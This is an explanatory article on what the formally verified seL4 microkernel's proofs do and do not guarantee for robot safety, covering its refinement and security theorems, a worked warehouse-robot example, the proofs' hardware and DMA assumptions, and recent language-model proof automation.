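# What a formally verified kernel such as seL4 can and cannot guarantee about robot safety

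## Kernels, robot software and what a safety guarantee would have to say

seL4 is a small operating-system kernel, the part of a computer's software that has full control of the hardware. In 2009 it became the first kernel with a machine-checked mathematical proof that its code behaves only as its specification allows. Gernot Heiser, one of its creators and a professor at UNSW Sydney, has written several accessible accounts of it. Heiser (2026), in *seL4*, lists autonomous aircraft, national security systems and production electric cars from the manufacturer NIO among its uses.

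Robots are another obvious use for a verified kernel, because a fault in a robot's software can injure people as well as lose data. But the kernel is one of many programs in a robot, and it has no information about where people are standing or how fast an arm is moving. How much a proof about the kernel supports the claim that a robot will not hurt anyone depends on the rest of the machine and on the exact wording of the claim.

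### What a kernel does

The kernel is the software that runs in a processor's kernel mode, where code can reach all of the memory and every device. It shares out memory, processor time and devices among ordinary programs, which run in user mode and can reach only what the kernel permits. The kernel can therefore contain the damage if an ordinary program goes wrong, but nothing contains the damage if the kernel itself goes wrong.

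Linux keeps file storage, networking and device drivers (the programs that operate hardware such as cameras, disks and motors) inside the kernel, which has about 20 million lines of code. Nobody has counted its bugs, but a common rule of thumb of one to three per thousand lines gives 20,000 to 60,000, and *The seL4 Microkernel* (Heiser, 2025) also estimates tens of thousands. A bug in the wifi driver, for example, can corrupt a robot's steering program because the driver is part of the same privileged code as the rest of the kernel.

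A microkernel is a kernel cut down to the few mechanisms that need full privilege. The seL4 Foundation's *Frequently Asked Questions on seL4* takes its test for what stays inside from a 1995 paper by Jochen Liedtke. A concept belongs in the kernel only if moving it out would stop the system from providing a function it must have. Files, network connections and drivers all fail that test, so ordinary programs provide them. seL4 has about 10,000 to 12,000 lines of code. By the rule of thumb, a kernel of that size would still have 10 to 36 bugs, and the commercial microkernels QNX, INTEGRITY and Lynx have all had critical vulnerabilities, as Heiser points out.

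A microkernel mostly provides isolation, which means that one program can affect or observe another only through channels the system's designer provided. seL4 does this with capabilities, unforgeable tokens that each give a program specific rights to one object, such as a page of memory or a message channel. A program without the token for the motor hardware cannot operate the motors, whatever bugs it has. In a study of known critical Linux compromises, Heiser's group judged that a microkernel design would have eliminated 29% of them and made another 55% less than critical. The group was assessing its own kind of design, and the study covered computer break-ins rather than injuries.

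The drawback is that seL4 comes with no file system, networking or drivers. Heiser calls it "the assembly language of OSes". Developers have to write the missing services or reuse existing ones, usually by running a complete copy of Linux in a virtual machine, a simulated computer in which Linux runs as if it had the hardware to itself. The virtual machine is isolated like any other program on the system, so Linux can crash or be taken over by an attacker without the same happening to the other programs.

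### What a machine-checked proof is

Formal verification means proving mathematically, with a computer checking the proof, that a program meets a stated specification. It involves four things.

- The specification is a description, in mathematical logic, of everything the program may do.
- The code is the program itself. For seL4 that is mostly C.
- The proof is an argument that every behaviour of the code is one the specification allows. In symbols, B(code) ⊆ B(specification), where B stands for the set of possible behaviours. This property is functional correctness.
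- The checker is a program that accepts the argument only if each step follows from the rules of logic. The seL4 proofs use one named Isabelle/HOL, and Heiser puts the core that does the checking at a few tens of thousands of lines.

Suppose, for example, that a function takes two 32-bit numbers, a requested speed and a correction, and must return a speed between −1 and 1 metres per second. The two inputs have about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ combinations. Testers can try a few billion of them, but a proof covers them all because it is based on the function's structure rather than on individual values.

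But if the engineer who wrote the specification typed 10 instead of 1, code that returns 10 will satisfy the specification, the checker will accept the proof, and the robot will run ten times too fast. No proof can entirely rule out this kind of mistake. Heiser says of seL4 that what people expect from a specification is informal, so nobody can prove that the specification matches it. Every such proof also has assumptions, which it does not check, such as that the processor works as modelled.

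The first such proof for seL4 took 11 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof script for 8,500 lines of C. The effort grows roughly with the square of the specification's size, which is why the verified kernel is very small and the rest of a robot's software usually has no such proof.

### The layers of a robot's software

The bottom layer is the hardware, which includes the processor, memory, sensors, motors and brakes. The kernel runs on the hardware, and the drivers run inside the kernel or outside it.

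Middleware, the message-passing layer that lets separate programs work together, sits above the drivers. The usual choice is ROS 2, the second version of the Robot Operating System. Despite its name, ROS is a set of libraries and services, as Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026) explain in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, and it needs a real operating system underneath. That can be Linux, Windows, macOS or a real-time system, according to *AUTOSAR AP and ROS 2 Collaboration Framework* (2025). ROS programs, called "nodes", publish messages on named "topics" that other nodes subscribe to. The publisher doesn't need to know which nodes subscribe.

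The motion controller turns a planned movement into motor commands and continually corrects them using sensor readings. Perception software uses camera images and other readings to work out what is around the robot, and planning software picks a route or a sequence of movements. These parts run at different speeds. In Gammelli and colleagues' example drone, object detection runs about 30 times a second, the 3D map updates twice a second, the planner produces a new trajectory 10 times a second, and the flight controller runs 200 times a second. A motor command may therefore be based on a map that is half a second old.

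The two-armed repair cell in *A Modular Dual-Arm Robotic Cell for Disassembly and Repair* (2026) is a current industrial example of the same structure. Perception and learned skills feed a task layer, which requests a trajectory from a motion planner, and a controller drives the arms. Force readings from the wrists flow back along the same path and can trigger a fallback when the force gets too high.

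The top layer is the newest. A learned policy is a neural network that turns sensor data and instructions directly into robot actions, and it can replace much of the separate perception and planning. Lee, Chae and Park (2026), in *Harness Engineering for Physical AI*, describe three ways it differs from the conventional component it replaces. Its output is a sample from a probability distribution, with no range fixed in advance. Its running time depends on the input and has no tight known bound. The size and timing of its messages also vary. Engineers could get bounds on all three from the design of a conventional component, but they have to impose them on a learned policy from outside.

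### Safety and security

A robot is secure if an attacker cannot gain control of it or disturb its work. It is safe if it does not cause harm. *Robot hazards* (2018) defines safety by what the robot may do to its surroundings and security by what the surroundings may do to the robot. *Cybersecurity in Robotics* (2021) adds that an attacker has aims and plans, whereas safety problems often have natural causes. A designer can choose a tolerable range of natural disturbances and build for the worst of them, but an attacker looks for whatever the designer left out.

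Safety and security can each hold without the other. In December 2015 a driverless forklift killed a 45-year-old dock coordinator at a water-bottling plant in Washington State. The vehicle stopped and sounded an alarm whenever its sensors detected an obstacle, and it resumed as soon as somebody removed the obstacle, unless that person had first pressed the emergency stop. Investigators believe that the man reached under the raised forks, outside the sensors' field, to pull away a strip of plastic wrap, and the forks came down once it was gone. The state's preliminary account, in eLCOSH's *Warehouse Worker Crushed by Forks of Laser Guided Vehicle*, mentions no attacker, and the vehicle normally restarted this way, so even perfect security would not have prevented his death.

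The opposite case is from February 2026. Sammy Azdoufal, a software engineer, wanted to steer his new DJI robot vacuum with a game controller and extracted the token that proved he owned it. DJI's servers then gave him an owner's access to nearly 7,000 vacuums in 24 countries, including live cameras, microphones and floor plans, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *One man accidentally gained access to thousands of robot vacuums*. TechRadar's *A simple hack gave the owner of a brand new DJI Romo* reports that he gained control of the machines themselves. Neither account mentions an injury, partly through luck, since Azdoufal reported the flaw instead of using it, and partly because a robot vacuum is small and weak. The same flaw in a fleet of forklifts would also have been a safety problem. The main link between security and safety is that whoever controls a dangerous machine can make it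 do dangerous things.

### An example robot and its guarantee

Take a wheeled warehouse robot with one arm, running seL4 on a single computer. Six programs matter:

- a camera driver;
- a network driver, which receives orders from the warehouse;
- a learned policy inside a Linux virtual machine, together with ROS 2 and software that detects people in the camera images;
- a motion controller, which turns the policy's requests into wheel and joint speeds;
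- a speed monitor, which checks each command before it reaches the motors and lowers any that exceed the current limit;
- a motor driver, the only program that holds the capability for the motors.

The speed monitor is a run-time monitor, a small program that checks commands while the robot runs and replaces unsafe ones with safe ones. It permits high speed only while it keeps receiving fresh reports that nobody is near.

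These programs compete for one processor. Heiser (2026) gives a similar example in *MCS Safety*. A control loop runs every 20 milliseconds and needs some milliseconds of processor time each run. A network driver needs only microseconds, but it loses data if it can't interrupt the control loop. The control loop is more critical because its failure can injure someone. Heiser requires that engineers be able to analyse the critical program without assuming anything about how the less critical one uses memory or time.

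One would want a guarantee that whenever any part of the robot touches a person, that part is moving no faster than a set speed, v_set.

The words "that part" matter because an arm can move faster than the base that carries it. If the base rolls at 0.2 metres per second while an arm 0.8 metres long swings forward at one radian per second, the gripper moves at up to 1.0 metre per second. A limit on wheel speed alone would not account for the arm's motion. The sentence is also weaker than "the robot hurts nobody" because it allows slow contact. Forks that come down slowly on a man who cannot get out can kill him without violating the guarantee.

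There are two ways to make the sentence true. The robot can stay at or below v_set all the time. Or it can go faster when nobody is near and slow down before anyone gets within reach, and then it has to detect people early enough. Let v be its speed, a its braking deceleration, u the speed of a person walking towards it, and T the time from a person's coming into view to the start of braking. The distance at which it must detect the person is

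d = vT + (v² − v_set²)/(2a) + u · (T + (v − v_set)/a)

The first two terms are how far the robot travels before it is down to v_set, and the last is how far the person walks in the meantime. With v = 2 m/s, v_set = 0.25 m/s, a = 2 m/s², u = 1.6 m/s and T = 0.2 s, d is about 3.1 metres. Each further tenth of a second of delay adds 36 centimetres. These values are only illustrative, but they show how one sentence about people turns into requirements on brakes, timing and vision at once. For the faster robot, all of the following have to be true together:

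| Layer | What has to be true in the example robot |
|---|---|
| Hardware | The processor and memory work as their documentation describes. The wheel and joint sensors give the true speed. The brakes achieve a on the actual floor with the actual load. |
| Kernel | No program can alter the monitor, the controller or the motor driver except through its permitted channels, and the designer set up the right channels. The critical programs get the processor on time. |
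| Drivers | The motor driver passes on the monitor's commands unchanged and adds none of its own. The camera driver delivers current images. |
| Middleware | Messages arrive complete and soon enough to keep the total delay within T. |
| Motion controller and speed monitor | The monitor applies the right limit to the fastest-moving point of the robot, arm included, and drops to v_set when reports stop arriving. The controller can carry out the reduced command without tipping over or dropping its load on someone. |
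| Perception and planning | The software detects every person by distance d, including someone kneeling or half hidden behind a pallet, and never reports a clear path when there is none. |
| Learned policy | It may request any speed, provided the monitor catches the unsafe requests. It must not disturb the person-detection software, which shares its virtual machine. |

The guarantee needs far fewer conditions if the robot never exceeds v_set. The perception row and the condition on the learned policy are no longer needed, because the guarantee then holds whether or not the robot detects anyone. The drawback for the warehouse is that the robot is slow even when nobody is nearby.

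## The proofs about seL4 and what they state

The kernel has one row in the example robot's table, but most of the other rows depend on it. Heiser argues that a computer system "can only be as reliable as its operating system". In the robot, a kernel bug could overwrite the speed monitor's limit. The monitor would then pass on unsafe commands, however carefully its programmers had checked its code.

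This argument applies to every safety function that runs on the kernel. It doesn't apply to those that don't use the kernel, such as an emergency stop that cuts the motors' power directly or a speed limiter on a separate small processor. It also shows only that a reliable kernel is necessary, not that it is sufficient. Anjana Rajan, who heads Atalanta, warns in the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Summit 2026 Abstracts* (2026) that every component can behave as proved while the whole system stays unpredictable.

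### From the specification to the C code

The 2009 proof connects three descriptions of the same kernel. The abstract specification gives the effect of every kernel call but not how the kernel achieves it. The executable specification adds the data structures and algorithms. The third description is the C code, which programmers wrote by hand for speed. Gerwin Klein, Heiser and their colleagues proved that the C code refines the executable specification, meaning that it has no behaviour the specification forbids, and that the executable specification refines the abstract one. The C code therefore refines the abstract specification.

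A toy example shows what such a proof involves. Suppose part of a kernel keeps track of which programs are ready to run.

| Operation | Specification: a set A of ready programs | Code: an array q with two counters, head and tail |
|---|---|---|
| add p | A becomes A ∪ {p} | write p at q[tail], then raise tail by 1 |
| pick | remove any member of A and return it, or return "idle" if A is empty | return q[head], then raise head by 1 |

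The prover first writes down a relation R that links the two columns: the entries from q[head] to q[tail − 1] are exactly the members of A, each appearing once. Then every operation has to preserve R. With σ for a state of the specification and s for a state of the code, the rule is

if R(σ, s) holds and the code can go from s to s′, then the specification can go from σ to some σ′ for which R(σ′, s′) holds.

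Forward simulation shows that every run of the code corresponds to a run that the specification allows, by proving that the two start out matched and that every step keeps them matched.

If the camera driver and the motion controller are both ready, in that order, the code picks the camera driver. The specification allows either, and afterwards both columns contain only the motion controller. But attempting the proof exposes three bugs in the four instructions. First, if the motion controller is added a second time, the array gets a second copy while the set stays the same, because a set has no duplicates. R then fails, and the proof gets stuck until somebody adds a check to the code. Second, the proof gets stuck on an empty list, where the specification returns "idle" and the code returns whatever happens to be in memory. Third, tail eventually runs off the end of the array.

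"Each appearing once" is an invariant, a fact that must stay true. Every kernel operation must preserve it, including operations unrelated to the list that might overwrite it by accident. Klein, Heiser and colleagues proved more than 150 invariants for seL4. Proving them took about 80% of the effort of linking the two specifications.

The real scheduler has the same structure. In the 2009 abstract specification, the kernel may run any ready program or none at all. The executable specification narrows this to taking turns in order of priority, and the C code implements it with arrays and pointers. Because the abstract specification allows the kernel to run nothing, a kernel that left the processor idle forever would satisfy that part of it, even though the robot's motion controller would never run.

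The proof does not assume that the programs running on the kernel behave well. In its model, they can change any memory they have write access to, in any way, at any moment. The proof therefore covers buggy programs, hostile programs, and neural networks that nobody understands.

### What correctness rules out

Functional correctness excludes whole classes of bugs without anyone having to name each one. The specification does not allow the kernel to write past the end of an array, follow a null pointer or loop forever, so code that did any of these could not be proved correct. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs* also lists memory leaks and arithmetic exceptions among the excluded bugs.

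The C proof uncovered 144 defects in the kernel's C code, in addition to the 16 that student projects and a port to another processor had exposed before the proof started in earnest. Many were typos or misreadings of the specification. For example, the interrupt controller on the Arm processor returns 0xFF when no interrupt is waiting, but one place in the kernel compared the value with NULL. Simple mistakes like this were often enough to crash the kernel or open a security hole.

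Since then, according to the seL4 Foundation, nobody has found a functional correctness defect in the verified code. The Foundation promotes seL4, but it also cites researchers with no stake in the kernel who tested C compilers with random programs. They spent about six years of processor time on CompCert, a compiler with a similar proof. As of early 2011, CompCert was the only compiler they had tested whose development version gave them no wrong-code errors.

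The proofs do not guarantee that the specification is right, as Heiser says. He and Klein's team imagine a cynic who objects that the code merely has "precisely the same bugs that the specification contains". They concede the point but reply that the abstract specification is a third of the size of the C code and uses simpler concepts, so people can check it more easily.

seL4's specification did in fact contain mistakes. Sewell, Winwood and colleagues, in *seL4 Enforces Integrity*, mention a small number of access control violations that earlier proof work had found in it. They came from rights that made little sense, such as read-only access to a thread (a running strand of a program), and the developers removed those rights. Perfectly correct C code would have had the same flaws.

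People can, however, prove that a specification has particular properties. The security theorems do this, and they come after one more step in the chain of proofs.

### From the C code to the binary

A processor runs machine code, also known as the binary, which a compiler produces from C code. seL4's developers use GCC, which has hundreds of thousands of lines of code and has not been proved correct. GCC may have a bug, or it may interpret C differently from the people who wrote the proof. For example, programmers sometimes test for overflow by checking whether x + 1 is less than x. The C standard leaves signed integer overflow undefined, so a compiler may assume it never happens and delete the test. A proof that relied on the test would then not apply to the binary.

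Translation validation solves this by checking the compiler's output instead of the compiler. A separate set of tools proves that the finished binary matches the meaning that the seL4 proofs give to the C code. If GCC compiles the code incorrectly, this proof fails for that binary. Thomas Sewell and colleagues first built the tools, and Nick Spinale of Colias Group is now extending them. Spinale writes in his seL4 Foundation abstract that they remove concerns about both bugs in the compiler's optimisations and differences over what C means.

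The full chain is then

B(binary) ⊆ B(C code) ⊆ B(executable specification) ⊆ B(abstract specification),

where B again stands for the set of possible behaviours. A property that holds for every behaviour of the abstract specification therefore holds for the machine code. This is very convenient, because it lets people prove things about the short, simple description and apply them to the program that actually runs.

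### Integrity, confidentiality and availability

The security theorems refer to an access policy, which defines what each program may do. The policy is a directed graph whose nodes are the programs and the channels between them, and whose edges are rights such as read, write, send and receive.

Integrity limits what a program can change. Let a be the running program, s the state of the system when a calls the kernel, and s′ the state when the kernel returns. Write x(s) for the contents of an object x in state s. Then for every x,

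x(s) ≠ x(s′) ⇒ the access policy lets a change x in that way.

The words "in that way" are needed because different rights allow different changes. A program may change its own objects in any way. If it has the right to send on a channel, it may also deliver a message to a program waiting there and wake that program, but that right doesn't let it access the rest of the receiver's memory. The theorem holds for any sequence of kernel calls under the same access policy. Between calls, the processor's memory hardware confines each program to the pages the kernel gave it.

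Sewell and colleagues proved a companion theorem, authority confinement, which stops programs from collecting new rights. If H(s) is the set of rights that programs hold in state s, and P is the set of rights in the access policy, then

H(s) ⊆ P ⇒ H(s′) ⊆ P.

Both theorems place conditions on the access policy:

- The running program must not have complete control over another program, since there would be no point in separating them.
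- It has every right over itself.
- If one program can pass capabilities to another along a channel, the access policy has to treat the two as a single program.
- A device can send an interrupt (a signal that it needs attention) while any program is running. The access policy therefore has to let the running program "send" that signal to the device's driver.

These conditions apply to one program at a time, and a system can contain programs that fail them. Sewell and colleagues describe a box that connects a terminal to either of two networks without letting information pass between them. A large, untrusted copy of Linux does the routing. A small manager program deletes that copy and starts a fresh one whenever the user switches networks. The theorems apply to Linux but not to the manager, which has control over everything, so somebody has to verify the manager's code.

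Confidentiality limits what a program can learn. Take two states, s and t, that differ only in things that program a has no right to read, and write s ~ t for "a cannot tell them apart". Put simply, the theorem is

s ~ t ⇒ s′ ~ t′

after the same step from each. This is harder to prove than integrity because it compares two runs instead of checking one, and a simplified description of the kernel can hide a source of information that the real code has. Murray, Matichuk and colleagues (2013) had to modify seL4 before the theorem held, whereas the integrity proof needed no changes to the kernel. Confidentiality also holds only between "domains", groups of programs that take turns on the processor according to a schedule set in advance. And it leaves some covert channels open. A program may still learn something from how long an operation takes, for instance, because the proofs don't model time.

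Availability means that one program cannot interfere with another's access to resources. Unusually, the seL4 kernel has no memory pool of its own. To have the kernel create something, a program must supply memory from its own share, so it can exhaust only that share. Separate mechanisms control access to processor time.

Integrity matters most for the speed guarantee, because it protects the monitor and the motor driver from tampering. Availability matters too, since the monitor can't work without memory. Confidentiality would protect the camera images and the warehouse's floor plan, but the robot can still move safely if both leak.

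### The example robot's access table

Suppose the designer gives the six programs the following capabilities and no others.

| Program | Capabilities it holds | What it can affect outside itself |
|---|---|---|
| Camera driver | Camera hardware; write access to the image buffer | The images that the virtual machine receives |
| Network driver | Network hardware; send on the order channel | The orders that the virtual machine receives |
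| Linux virtual machine (learned policy, ROS 2, person detection) | Read access to the image buffer; receive orders; send on the request channel and the report channel | Movement requests to the motion controller; reports to the speed monitor that nobody is near |
| Motion controller | Receive requests; read access to the sensor page; send on the command channel | Commands to the speed monitor |
| Speed monitor | Receive commands and reports; read access to the sensor page; send on the motor channel | Commands to the motor driver |
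| Motor driver | Motor and sensor hardware; receive on the motor channel; write access to the sensor page | The motors; the speed readings that the controller and monitor see |

The only route to the motors goes through the speed monitor. No program controls another, and no channel can carry capabilities, so the table meets the conditions on control and on passing capabilities.

Suppose an attacker takes over the whole virtual machine, or the learned policy malfunctions. The integrity theorem implies that the virtual machine can't write to the motor hardware or change the monitor's code or stored speed limit. Authority confinement implies that it can't later acquire the capability for the motors. These conclusions follow from the table and the theorems alone, so nobody has to examine Linux's millions of lines of code or the network's weights.

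But the virtual machine can still send an unsafe request, such as a command to move towards a person at two metres per second. The access policy allows that message, and the kernel does not interpret its contents. Whether the robot then hits someone at full speed depends on the monitor, and the theorem doesn't show that the monitor works correctly. A monitor with a sign error would pass on dangerous commands through a channel the policy allows it to use.

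This table has a worse problem. The person-detection software is in the same virtual machine as the learned policy, so the kernel treats them as one program and doesn't stop either from changing the other's data. A compromised policy could overwrite the detector's results and report that nobody is near. The monitor would then allow high speed, even though the integrity theorem still held. The designer can fix this by moving the detector into a second virtual machine and giving only that machine the report channel. The kernel would then prevent the policy from forging reports, although the detector could still miss a person. The original table is good enough for a robot that never exceeds v_set.

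Interrupts leave a smaller gap. A motor interrupt can arrive while Linux is running, so the access policy has to permit signals from the virtual machine to the channel on which the motor driver receives interrupts. Linux can't send such a signal because it holds no capability for that channel, but the integrity theorem alone doesn't rule one out. A careful motor driver would check the hardware after an interrupt and never treat the interrupt itself as a command to move.

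Everything above also depends on the running system matching the table. seL4 gives the first program control of all free memory, and that program hands out the capabilities. This step also has a proof for some configurations. The developer writes the table in a language named capDL, and a verified start-up program sets up the system to match.

### Which processors have which proofs

The proofs apply to specific combinations of processor, board and kernel options, known as verified configurations. The seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations* lists them but was already out of date by late 2026. Proofcraft (2026), a company that maintains and extends the proofs, announced two large additions over the summer. The summary below includes both. "Virtual machines" means the configuration uses the processor's hypervisor mode, which seL4 needs to host Linux.

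| Configuration | Functional correctness | Integrity | Confidentiality | Binary | Virtual machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit Arm (Sabre Lite board) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| 32-bit Arm with hypervisor mode (Tegra TK1, Odroid XU4) | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| 64-bit Arm (Jetson TX2) | Yes | Yes | Yes, August 2026 | No | Yes |
| 64-bit RISC-V (HiFive) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, 2021 | No |
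| 64-bit RISC-V with MCS | Yes, June 2026 | No | No | No | No |
| 64-bit x86 | Yes | No | No | No | No |

The RISC-V entry for the binary comes from *seL4 on RISC-V Verified to Binary Code* (Heiser, 2021). The Foundation's list doesn't include it, so anyone relying on it should check that it still applies to the current version. The x86 proof also leaves out the fast path, a shortcut through the kernel for the most common messages. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues) describes a proof of that shortcut.

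The example robot runs Linux in a virtual machine, so it needs hypervisor mode and the integrity proof. Only 64-bit Arm has both. The confidentiality proof that Proofcraft announced on 21 August 2026 completed the security proofs for that architecture at the level of the C code. Virtual machines were part of what made this proof difficult. Ryan Barry of Proofcraft explains in his seL4 Foundation abstract that the state of a virtual processor, and of the floating-point unit, is held in physical registers and can remain there when the kernel switches to another program, which might then read it. The team needed new proof techniques to deal with this.

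A builder who chooses 64-bit Arm gives up other things, because no configuration in the table has everything the robot needs. There is no proof of the binary, so the builder has to trust the compiler. The proof of MCS, the version of seL4 that can cap each program's processor time, exists only for RISC-V so far. The verified start-up program is available on the Sabre Lite, but Proofcraft has only begun that work for 64-bit Arm. The proofs also cover only one processor core, and the Jetson TX2 has six.

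Proof coverage also depends on the board, even within one architecture. The seL4 Foundation's *Supported platforms* lists the Raspberry Pi 4 and 5 under the 64-bit Arm proofs, but the depth of those proofs varies by board. Of the physical RISC-V boards it lists, only the HiFive Unleashed has a proof configuration.

### What the proofs cost, and what language models can do

Klein, Heiser and their colleagues put the total effort for the first proof at about 20 person-years, of which 11 went to the proof itself and 9 to languages, tools and libraries that later projects could reuse. Designing and writing the kernel took only 2.2 person-years. Within the proof, the link between the two specifications took 8 person-years and the link to the C code less than 3, because most of the hard thinking was already done by then. The team expected a similar kernel to need about 6 person-years of proof.

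Changes to the kernel can also require a lot of proof work. A new call that bundled several existing ones took less than a week to verify. But when the team added single-use "reply" capabilities, the change broke assumptions throughout the proof. It affected less than 5% of the code but took about a person-year to verify, or 17% of the original proof effort. The proofs have since grown to well over a million lines.

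Language models suit this work because the proof checker Isabelle rejects any faulty proof, so a wrong answer does little harm and a model can try any number of times.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification*, trained a fairly small model of 7 billion parameters to write a whole proof in one go and explain each step. Their method, AutoReal, proved 341 of 660 seL4 theorems (51.67%) with up to 256 attempts at each, and 37% with five attempts. It proved only 13 of 46 theorems that link the C code to the specification. The researchers also helped the model by giving it the definitions and earlier results that the human proof had used. Finding those is a good part of the work in a project with tens of thousands of theorems.

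He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification*, built a system that searches for proofs one step at a time. A model generates 128 possible next steps, Isabelle checks them, and other tools repair near misses and discard dead ends. If this search fails, the system runs Sledgehammer, Isabelle's standard automatic prover, on the most promising partial proofs. The full system proved up to 77.6% of its test theorems, compared with 40.3% for Sledgehammer alone. It proved 69.8% of a harder group of theorems, taken from parts of the project that were absent from the model's training data.

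The two percentages come from different test sets, so they don't show which system is better. They also understate the remaining work, because many seL4 theorems have very short proofs. The success rate of He and colleagues' system fell to about 20% where the human proof ran to more than ten lines, and the theorems it proved account for 36.2% of the lines of human proof. Both systems also started from theorems that people had already stated. In the original project, much of the effort went into working out which invariants to prove.

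Newer systems have completed much larger verification projects on other software. In Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), the company's model Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaProof Code*, used a team of AI agents to prove key security properties of the library behind the messaging app Signal, down to the machine code. The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, several times as much as seL4 has accumulated since 2009. At that rate, the work of writing proofs need not keep a robot's speed monitor or motor driver unverified for much longer. The Signal proofs still rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor descriptions that are not themselves verified, and a mistake in those would be as serious as one in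 seL4's specification.

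## What the proofs assume, and the faults found there

The theorems about seL4 all have the form A ⇒ P, where A is a list of assumptions about the machine and P is the useful conclusion, for example that the Linux virtual machine can't change the speed monitor's limit. If any assumption in A is false on a particular robot, the theorem is still true, but it doesn't establish P for that robot.

The seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* lists fairly few assumptions. The Foundation presents this as a strength, because people who want to trust the kernel can check a few specific items instead of many thousands of lines of code. A person can read some of these items, such as a few hundred lines of assembly, but a robot builder usually can't inspect a processor's design to check the assumption that it behaves as documented.

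### Assembly, start-up code, caches and hardware

seL4 has about 340 lines of assembly on Arm, which mainly handle entering and leaving the kernel. When an interrupt arrives, this code has to save the running program's registers (the processor's small internal stores) and later restore them. Suppose the speed monitor has just loaded its limit of 0.25 metres per second into a register when the network card interrupts it. If the assembly restores the wrong value, the monitor compares the next command with some other program's number. Its code and its memory are both intact, and it still lets the robot go too fast.

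About 1,200 lines of start-up code run before the proof applies. The proof shows that each later step preserves the kernel's invariants, but it assumes the start-up code has made them true. If that code mistakenly listed some of the kernel's own memory as free, the robot's first program could give that memory to the camera driver, and none of the theorems would apply from then on. The seL4 team once proved an earlier version of the start-up code correct against a detailed specification, but the current proofs don't cover it. In an seL4 Foundation abstract, Daniel Schwyn of Neutrality, which is building a cloud platform on seL4, proposes moving decisions about memory and devices out of the kernel's start-up code, partly to separate verified from unverified code more cleanly.

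The proofs also leave out most of what the processor does to speed up memory access. They assume that the kernel correctly manages the data caches and the translation lookaside buffer (TLB), a small store of recent address translations. If the kernel takes a page of memory from Linux and gives it to the speed monitor, but the old translation is still in the TLB, Linux can keep writing to the page and change the speed limit stored there. The processor may also hold an old camera image in its cache after the camera has put a new one in memory, so the detector examines a picture from before somebody stepped into the aisle.

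The proofs also assume that the team identified every condition needed to keep the kernel's view of memory consistent when the kernel itself uses address translation. The team worked out these conditions by hand and then proved that the kernel meets them, but the proof checker would not detect a missing condition. The Foundation says of this step, "you have to trust us".

The proofs also assume that the hardware works as modelled, is kept within its operating conditions and is not tampered with. A cosmic ray can flip a bit in memory. In the usual 32-bit format for fractions, 0.25 and 1.0 differ by one bit, so a single flip could raise the monitor's limit from 0.25 to 1.0 metre per second. The builder can deal with this risk by buying error-correcting memory, which repairs single flips.

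The assumption about side channels, such as timing, affects only the confidentiality theorem. On the robot, a compromised virtual machine might infer from small delays that the person detector is busy, but that wouldn't make the robot move faster. Rob Sison's group at UNSW is still verifying time protection, a set of kernel mechanisms meant to close such channels.

Finally, the proofs assume that higher-order logic is consistent and that the checker checked them correctly. The Foundation advises people worried about the proofs to worry about the other assumptions, which seems right given the faults described below.

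### Devices that write to memory by themselves

The assumption about direct memory access (DMA) causes the most trouble for robots. A camera that sends 30 colour images a second at 1920 × 1080 pixels produces about 187 megabytes a second. To save the processor from copying all this data, the driver gives the camera the address of a buffer, and the camera writes each image there directly. Network cards and graphics processors work the same way.

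seL4 isolates programs with the memory management unit (MMU), which checks every address that a program uses. The camera's writes don't pass through it. If a bug in the driver gives the camera the wrong address, the camera overwrites whatever is there, which could be the speed monitor's limit or the kernel. The access table for the example robot listed only the images that Linux receives as something the camera driver could affect. With DMA, a capability for the camera hardware can amount to write access to all of the robot's memory.

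The proofs assume that DMA devices are absent or do not misbehave. According to the seL4 Foundation, ordinary drivers can't break the kernel's security, but drivers for DMA devices "can and must be formally verified" for the proof to carry over. The Foundation also warns that on some architectures, writing to a read-only hardware register can halt the whole system, so drivers with direct access to hardware registers need verification too, or a verified component that checks their accesses. If the computer halts while the robot is moving at 2 metres per second, the outcome depends on whether the motor hardware stops by itself when commands cease.

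An IOMMU, which Arm calls the System MMU, checks the addresses that devices use. With the right settings, it would let the camera write to the image buffer and nowhere else. But software has to choose and maintain those settings, and the seL4 Foundation says that none of the verified configurations takes the IOMMU into account. A builder should still switch it on, since unverified protection against stray writes from the camera is much better than none, but can't cite the integrity theorem for that protection. In September 2026, Heiser's group was working on a clean model for IOMMU support.

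The graphics processor is a harder case than the camera. The example robot's table gave the Linux virtual machine no devices, but large neural networks usually run on a graphics processor, whose driver is normally part of Linux. If Linux controls the graphics processor directly and no IOMMU restricts it, an attacker who takes over Linux can use the processor to write to the speed monitor's memory. The speed monitor's integrity then depends on trusting Linux, which the integrity theorem was supposed to make unnecessary.

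One solution is to use two computers. Linux, the network card and the graphics processor go on the larger one. The speed monitor, the motion controller and the motor driver go on a small seL4 computer that has no DMA devices and receives requests over a serial cable. This costs more and takes up more space, but the builder doesn't need a verified graphics driver or a verified IOMMU to protect the monitor's memory.

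### Several processor cores

In *seL4 Multikernel Roadmap and Concurrency Verification*, Lewis (2024), a proof engineer at Proofcraft, called seL4 the world's most highly assured operating system kernel, but added in a footnote that this was true "only when running on a single core". That condition excludes most robot computers in practice, because vision and learned policies need a lot of processing power and builders use all the cores they have.

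The existing proofs treat each kernel call as a single step that nothing can interrupt. For example, the kernel checks that a page of memory is free before giving it to a program. On one core, nothing can happen between those two actions, but if the kernel runs on two cores at once, both may find the same page free, and one may give it to the speed monitor while the other gives it to Linux. A lock can prevent this, but someone then has to prove that the kernel uses the lock correctly everywhere.

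Programs can also interfere with the kernel by changing memory while the kernel is reading it on another core. (They can interfere with one another as well, which Lewis leaves to the system's designer.) Researchers have methods for proving small concurrent algorithms correct, but seL4 has more than 500 closely connected functions and a very large existing proof that its developers want to keep. In the current proofs, a kernel function is a mapping of the form

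state → set of (result, new state).

Proofcraft's prototype for concurrent proofs replaces this with

state → set of (trace, (result, new state)),

where the trace records the steps along the way, including changes made by other cores.

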